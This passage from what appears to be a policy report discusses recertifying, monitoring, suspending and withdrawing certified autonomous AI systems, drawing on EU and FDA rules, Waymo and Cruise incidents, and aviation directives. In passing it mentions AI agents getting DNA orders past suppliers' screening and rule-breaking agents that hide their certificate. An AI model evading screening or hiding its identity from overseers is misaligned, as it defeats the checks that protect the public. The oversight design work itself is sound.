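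These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have taken effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the requirements a conformity assessment would check a system against.

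As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require anyone to repeat an assessment after a substantial modification. In the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, EU legislators attributed this delay partly to late technical standards. The Act's prohibitions and AI literacy rules have applied since February 2025 (Data Protection Report, 2026).

### Would a new tool count?

The enzyme laboratory is not a medical device, and it would probably not be a high-risk system in Europe either. But the drafters of an exemption could apply either test to its tools:

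| New tool | American test | European test |
|---|---|---|
| A second make of plate reader, included in the original plan | No new application if it passes the planned tests | Not substantial, because the provider foresaw it |
| A protein purifier, not in the plan | Probably a new application, because larger amounts of concentrated protein could affect safety | Substantial if it affects compliance, for example on risk management |
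| An email account, not in the plan | Probably a new application, because the system can now contact outsiders | Probably substantial, because it affects cybersecurity and perhaps human oversight |

Under both laws, whether a new tool requires review depends on what the tool does and whether the company planned for it. The purifier is the hardest case in Europe, because a company could argue that the laboratory has the same purpose and still meets every requirement. The American threshold is easier to apply to the purifier, because a change only has to be capable of significantly affecting safety.

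Both laws give companies a reason to describe their future plans broadly. A company might write that its system "may connect to other laboratory equipment" and later claim to have foreseen the purifier. The FDA guards against this by expecting companies to describe a specific change and provide a test and a pass mark for it. The European definition does not itself require this much detail, so the American approach is the better model for an exemption.

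### A change log for the enzyme laboratory

The issuer could sort changes by which terms of the certificate they affect. If every term still holds, the company needs no review. If only a name or a record changes, the company notifies the issuer. If the change affects one or two limits that an inspector can test separately, a fast review is enough. The company needs full recertification if the change affects who decides what the laboratory makes, or substantially widens what the system can do or reach.

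The log below covers an invented year. The model stays at version 2.1 throughout, and the purpose is always faster digestion of polyester.

| Month | Change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The company installs a second copy of the simulation software | No review | The copy repeats a tool already on the certificate and adds no new action |
| March | A new laboratory manager takes over | Notification | The certificate names the manager, and an inspector has to know whom to question |
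| April | The system gets read-only access to a second internal database, which holds old polyester results | Fast review | The system has new information but no new action; an inspector can try to write to the database or reach other systems through it |
| June | The company moves the robots to a similar room two floors up | Fast review | The air filter, alarm and technician's route need new checks, but tests of the model remain valid |
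| September | The company stops requiring a biologist to approve each campaign | Full recertification | No person decides any longer what the laboratory makes, so the company needs a new autonomy case |
| November | A general-purpose AI agent replaces the fixed scheduling program | Full recertification | The combined system may no longer be narrow enough for the exemption |

An official who checked only the model's subject would have found nothing to review all year, except perhaps in November.

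Some of these decisions would change if the details were different. If the company had moved the robots to another town in June, it would have needed full recertification, because the neighbours, the building and the people on call would all have been different. The database would need a closer look if a general model could read it, since such a model might find uses for the data unrelated to polyester.

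Changes to the approval rule could also be small or large. The certificate allows up to 10 rounds of 20 plates for each approval, or 200 plates. If the company wants 12 rounds, the issuer can do a fast review of whether 240 plates are still safe under one approval. If it wants 500 rounds, the biologist will approve 10,000 plates at once, which is close to having no approval. The issuer should decide in advance how many rounds would require a new certificate.

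Small increases can also add up. If the limit rises by 20% every quarter, it will reach about 415 plates after a year, more than double the original. In an example from the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer of software that monitors intensive-care patients compares each retrained version with the original device instead of the previous version. An issuer could likewise measure every change from the last full certification.

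The company would first have to classify each change, as device manufacturers do when they decide whether a change fits their plan. It has an incentive to choose a category that requires less review. The issuer could discourage this by requiring a written reason for every classification, including for changes that need no review, and checking a sample.

### How many reviewers would this take?

Suppose an issuer has certified 200 systems. Each undergoes one reviewable change a month, and each review takes five person-days:

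200 × 12 × 5 = 12,000 person-days a year.

If a reviewer works 220 days a year, the issuer needs about 55 full-time reviewers, not counting those needed for first certificates or routine inspections. These numbers are assumptions, but one change a month seems plausible for an active laboratory, since the Ginkgo team changed GPT-5's set-up several times in six months. At one change a week, the same issuer would need about 236 reviewers.

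The flat five days also hides large differences between reviews. The next estimate divides the same 2,400 changes into three categories, again with assumed shares and times:

| Treatment | Share of changes | Number a year | Days each | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 50% | 1,200 | 0.5 | 600 |
| Fast review | 40% | 960 | 3 | 2,880 |
| Full recertification | 10% | 240 | 20 | 4,800 |
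| Total | 100% | 2,400 | | 8,280 |

This would take about 38 reviewers instead of 55. Full recertifications are only 10% of the changes but take 58% of the time. If they rose to 20% of the changes and fast reviews fell to 30%, the total would be 12,360 person-days, and the reduction in reviewers would disappear. The issuer's staffing therefore depends mostly on which changes it assigns to full recertification rather than fast review.

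### What would pre-approved ranges save?

An issuer could reduce the work further by certifying a range instead of a single value. The enzyme laboratory's certificate might allow any of three plate readers and up to 300 plates a campaign, as long as each change passes a test written into the certificate. The company would record each change and keep the test results for the next inspection.

If such ranges covered half of all changes, they would save 6,000 of the original 12,000 person-days. Reviewing the ranges first would take 2,000 person-days, at ten days per system, so the net saving in the first year would be 4,000 person-days, or the work of about 18 reviewers. In later years, the saving would be the work of about 27 reviewers, for as long as the ranges remained suitable.

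The American experience suggests that few companies might use these ranges. Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43, or 5.4%, had a change control plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). At that rate, 11 of the 200 certified systems would have ranges. These would save 330 person-days and take 110 to review, so the net saving in the first year would be 220 person-days, or one reviewer.

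That is probably too pessimistic for laboratories. Some manufacturers may not expect to change their devices significantly, while a laboratory that gets new equipment every few months has more to gain from a plan. Dabek and colleagues found that the process was generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, but they could not identify what kept other manufacturers from using it. An issuer could encourage companies to use ranges by charging for individual reviews.

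### What would pre-approved ranges miss?

A system may gain an unexpected ability. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the manufacturer retrains its software as planned and then notices that it can predict when a patient will become unstable, while the old version could only detect instability as it began. The manufacturer needs a new application if it wants to advertise this ability. For an exemption, the ability matters whether or not the company advertises it, so a certificate should require the company to report any unexpected ability, even if every change that led to it was within the approved range.

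Changes that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. An approved solvent might be harmless at 45°C but give off toxic vapour at 50°C, a temperature the issuer had approved for a different mixture. A certificate that allows four optional changes has only 16 possible configurations, but one that allows ten has 1,024 (2¹⁰), and nobody will test them all. This is another reason the FDA's advice to keep plans short makes sense.

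Some laboratories, like the one Bai and colleagues built, may develop new capabilities by themselves. The FDA is willing to consider plans for updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. A certificate could let such a laboratory improve how its robots handle an approved instrument, but require a review before it uses a new instrument or a new kind of chemistry.

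A range is least useful for changes that the operator doesn't control. If a laboratory rents a general model over the internet, the supplier may update it without warning. Lenz points out that generative AI may also change continuously, or drift in performance, without any distinct modification to trigger a check. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as ways for manufacturers to detect and respond to a supplier's updates. An issuer could require a contract that fixes the model's version and gives the laboratory enough notice to certify a replacement before the supplier withdraws it.

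## How would certified systems be watched, suspended and withdrawn?

Recertification depends on the company reporting its changes, and a system can go wrong even when nobody has changed it. Someone therefore has to watch certified systems between reviews and be able to stop one quickly. Driverless taxis are the best working example because they are narrow, highly autonomous and already supervised while they carry passengers.

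### Powers in British law

Britain has set out these powers in detail, though most are not yet in force. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle to drive itself in stated locations and circumstances. Each authorisation must name a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. The government can also license operators for journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, and these operators must detect and deal with problems on the way. No authorisation takes effect until it is listed on a public register.

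The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if the vehicle fails a requirement, breaks a traffic law or can no longer drive safely and legally in all its approved conditions. The Secretary of State can also suspend it temporarily on suspicion alone while officials investigate. A schedule to the UK Act lets them skip the ordinary procedure in urgent cases. Suspension on suspicion would suit an unattended laboratory, where proving a leak might take weeks.

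All these powers are in Part 1 of the Act, which was still not in force in June 2026. Part 5, which covers permits for driverless passenger services, took effect on 15 May, except for its section on civil penalties (Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). Permits last five years at most. A company has to apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires. If the government is slow to decide, the permit remains valid up to the five-year maximum (Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*). Britain therefore has a good legal text but little experience of using such powers, and less than California.

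### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The DMV said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another agency.

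Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play officials the whole video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

The crash began with a human driver's mistake, so a full account might have harmed Cruise less than the omission did. The DMV could correct its understanding of the crash only because a second agency had the rest of the evidence. A laboratory regulator would find this harder if the only record of an accident were on the company's server.

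### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has recalled its self-driving cars several times since late 2025. In American law, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which can be a software update rather than a repair at a garage.

The school-bus recall of December 2025 began with an update that changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that made them get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, some cars stopped correctly for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo described this interaction in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so a review of the new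 prediction method alone could easily have missed the problem.

Two more recalls followed in spring 2026. In one case, an empty car slowed for floodwater on a 40 mph road but did not stop (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). In the other, cars drove into freeway construction zones, including seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).

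| Fault | Cars | First event listed | New limits on where cars could drive | Software fix on every car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 17 November 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Still in development on 6 May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | After 20 April, and again from 19 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

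Driving restrictions reached Waymo's cars much sooner than software fixes did. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep all its cars off higher-speed roads that were likely to flood, narrowing their operational design domain while engineers worked on a permanent fix. The school-bus fix reached every car 56 days after the first known event, and the construction-zone fix took 79 days.

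Neither fix ended the problem. In January 2026, a Waymo car illegally passed another school bus in Austin, Texas, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations with cameras on its buses. The district therefore didn't need data from Waymo to show that the violations were continuing.

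Waymo's cars also went back into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Shortly afterwards, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

On 11 November California's DMV added a ban on freeway driving to Waymo's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped its freeway trips in other states too, and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

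The DMV let the cars keep using ordinary streets. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, taking the whole fleet off the road could have caused more injuries than it prevented, because some passengers would have driven themselves. A regulator could similarly suspend only a laboratory's overnight work, or only its experiments with a particular solvent.

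California can also act faster in emergencies. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can require a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes. A company whose cars don't comply risks losing some or all of its permit.

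### Orders to change a certified aircraft

Aviation regulators have long supervised aircraft after certifying them. A regulator approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, but it can still order changes after airlines have bought the aircraft. If it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive may require an inspection, a new part, different software or a limit on how pilots fly the aircraft. An airline that flies an affected aircraft without complying breaks the law.

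This system, called continuing airworthiness, also has reporting deadlines. In the United States, a manufacturer must report certain failures within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. Under international rules, the country responsible for an aircraft's design sends safety information to the countries where airlines have registered the aircraft, and each of those countries decides what its own airlines must do.

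The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a regulator's prompt order can still be inadequate. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 after flight-control software, responding to false readings from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. It did not order a change to the software, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March. China grounded the model the day after that crash, and the FAA followed two days later. The FAA lifted its grounding about 20 months later, after approving new software.

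An equivalent of aviation's airworthiness directives would be useful for exempt AI systems because one accident can reveal a danger at many sites. If an enzyme laboratory found that its incubator could overheat despite its limit, the issuer could order every laboratory with the same incubator to replace a part, including those with valid certificates. To find those laboratories, the issuer would need a register that listed equipment as well as operators.

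### Which conditions fail outside driving?

Waymo's regulators could act quickly partly because the company owns every car. It could count the affected vehicles exactly and update them without having to find or persuade any owners. The cars also drive in public, where bus cameras, police officers and other drivers can record their mistakes. Other autonomous systems lack some of these advantages:

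| Condition | Driverless taxis | Unattended laboratory | Agent on a rented server | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known operator | Yes | Yes, if it has a certificate | Often only the server company knows | Often nobody knows |
| Countable systems | Yes | Yes | Difficult, because an operator can start copies in seconds | No |
| Visible accidents | Usually | Only some | Rarely | Depends on how people use it |
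| Remote updates | Yes | Only if its network allows them | Yes, if the supplier hosts the model | No |

A laboratory is most like a taxi fleet, since its robots have serial numbers and stay in one building. But its isolation, which makes it safer, also makes it harder to stop from outside. The sample certificate for the enzyme laboratory allows connections only to the laboratory's instruments and one internal database, so neither the model's developer nor a regulator could send the system an emergency update.

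One solution is a separate switch that cuts power to the robots and that the AI cannot operate. The technician could use it in person, and the regulator could trigger it over its own line. The refrigerator and air filter would need to be on another circuit, because the bacteria would still be there after the robots stopped.

A company that rents out servers can shut down an agent running on one within seconds if it knows which customer is responsible. But finding the agent is hard, because the owner of a website it is attacking may see only an unfamiliar network address. Requiring the agent to present a certificate number to every service it uses would help, although an agent that is breaking the rules might not present it.

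### When anyone can download the model

A regulator can't recall a model once its weights are public. The developer can delete the official copy and publish a corrected version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using and copying it. The certificate therefore has to apply to a particular operator's installation of the model. Withdrawing it means the operator may no longer run the model with the robots or accounts in that installation, even if copies exist elsewhere.

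A regulator can then cut off what the installation needs. It can order a laboratory to disconnect its robots, ask a cloud company to close an account, or have a supplier stop filling orders. It can also revoke credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program into other systems.

Credentials work best if they expire quickly. Suppose a certified agent needs a key from the issuer to use a cloud laboratory, and each key lasts 24 hours. If the issuer suspends the certificate, it stops issuing keys, and the agent loses access within a day even if nobody knows which server it is on. If keys lasted a year, someone would have to find and cancel each one. But with short-lived keys, a long failure of the issuer's computers would lock out every certified agent, so each laboratory would need to be able to stop safely without a new key.

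This doesn't help when the model needs no outside service. Someone can run a small enzyme model on a private computer and read its designs without any account. To make the enzymes, they still need DNA, which suppliers can refuse to sell. This barrier is useful but imperfect, since some AI agents have outperformed human experts at getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening.

Publishing the weights is therefore a much bigger decision than certifying one laboratory. Before a developer publishes them, an issuer should test the model with tools the developer doesn't plan to give it, because other people will add them. Withdrawing certification would still affect hospitals, universities and insured companies, which have reasons to obey the law, but it would have little effect on someone who intended to break it.

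### Harm that nobody sees or reports

A reporting deadline usually starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company can avoid reporting by not checking its logs. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's security team may have taken weeks to notice the incident, and a 24-hour reporting deadline would not have shortened that part of the 83-day delay. If OpenAI had also been required to review its logs every week, and the review had caught the breach, the agency would have known within about eight days.

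Routine reports can also come too late. California's revised proposal of December 2025, described in Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, would have companies report failures of the driving system monthly during driverless testing and quarterly once they had a deployment permit. On a quarterly schedule, the enzyme laboratory could finish nine campaigns, or 1,800 plates, between reports if each round took one day.

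Spot inspections can find what a company misses or hides, but mainly if it happens often. Suppose the technician who should be on call is unavailable one night in ten, and an inspector makes 12 unannounced visits a year on random nights. The chance that at least one visit reveals the problem is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

If the technician is unavailable only one night in a hundred, the chance that a year of monthly visits will detect it falls to about 11%. Detecting rare failures requires continuous records, such as those from door sensors and an air monitor that sends its readings straight to the regulator. Monthly visits also take a lot of staff time. At two person-days a visit, 200 certified systems would require 4,800 person-days a year, the work of about 22 full-time inspectors.

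If a company loses its certificate whenever it reports an accident, its staff will hesitate to report one. A regulator could instead be lenient when a company promptly and fully reports an honest mistake, and withdraw certificates only from companies that conceal accidents or repeatedly fail to fix the cause. It would still have to stop a dangerous laboratory immediately, even if the company had reported the danger promptly.

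### What the draft agreement could reach

Scher and colleagues would give the main international decisions to an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, while a technical body coordinates the restrictions and checks compliance. Three procedures in their draft might seem to cover an exempt system already in use: thirty-day emergency changes, inspections and technical reviews.

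The emergency changes concern the agreement's technical rules. If a new algorithm suddenly made training much more efficient, the coalition could lower the threshold at which a training run needs approval. A battery company might then need approval to train a new model, but the change would not affect the model already running its furnace, because the thresholds apply to training.

Inspectors could reach some systems in use. Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections, in which one side demands access to a suspicious site, among the methods for finding hidden AI chips. Inspectors would also have continuing physical access to chips in monitored facilities, to check that nobody was using them for restricted activities. But running an exempt laboratory is not a restricted activity, and a small laboratory could have too few chips to be monitored.

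Technical reviews come closest. The coalition's experts test models developers have trained under its rules, and the results help the coalition decide whether to change those rules. A review could show that the battery model was more capable than expected, but it would not cover the furnace, the alarm or the staff rota. It also would not by itself shut anything down.

None of the three procedures gives anyone the power to suspend an exempt system because of how it operates. The coalition's enforcement measures, such as economic sanctions, are aimed at governments and projects that pursue superintelligence, so they would be poorly suited to dealing with a faulty air filter. The American bill would not fill this gap either, because the new agency that Sanders and Casar want would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle, and a small battery model is not a frontier system.

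### Who should hold each power?

A national regulator is best placed to suspend a certified system, since it can enter the operator's building and its orders have legal force there. In an emergency, the operator has to act first because its staff are nearest. An international body would be too far away to do either job, but it could pass on warnings and check whether national regulators were protecting companies from their own countries.

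For the enzyme laboratory, the powers might look like this:

| Power or duty | Holder | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robots | The company's technician | Immediately after an alarm |
| Keep and review logs | The company, which sends the regulator a daily copy | Review at least weekly |
| Report a serious incident | The company | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Inspect without notice | National regulator | Monthly at first, then less often if the record is good |
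| Restrict or suspend the certificate | National regulator | Immediately, on reasonable suspicion |
| Withdraw the certificate | National regulator, subject to appeal | After an investigation |
| Renew the certificate | National regulator, if the company applies | Every two years |
| Warn other countries | International body | Within a day of a suspension for a fault that other sites may share |
| Audit the national regulators | International body | Every year |

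The deadlines are suggestions. Certificates would last two years, rather than the five-year maximum for British taxi permits, because a laboratory that makes one reviewable change a month would make 60 in five years. Expiry also means that the company has to show that the laboratory is still safe, without the regulator first having to show that something is wrong, as it would to withdraw a certificate early.

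Other countries should also be able to stop recognising a certificate without waiting for the regulator that issued it, as China did with the 737 MAX. This matters most for cloud laboratories, whose customers, robots and AI supplier may be in three different countries. The country where the robots are can stop the experiments, but it can't readily seize logs held on a server in another country. Britain's Act addresses part of this problem by letting the government collect information from a company to share with a foreign regulator that asks for it.
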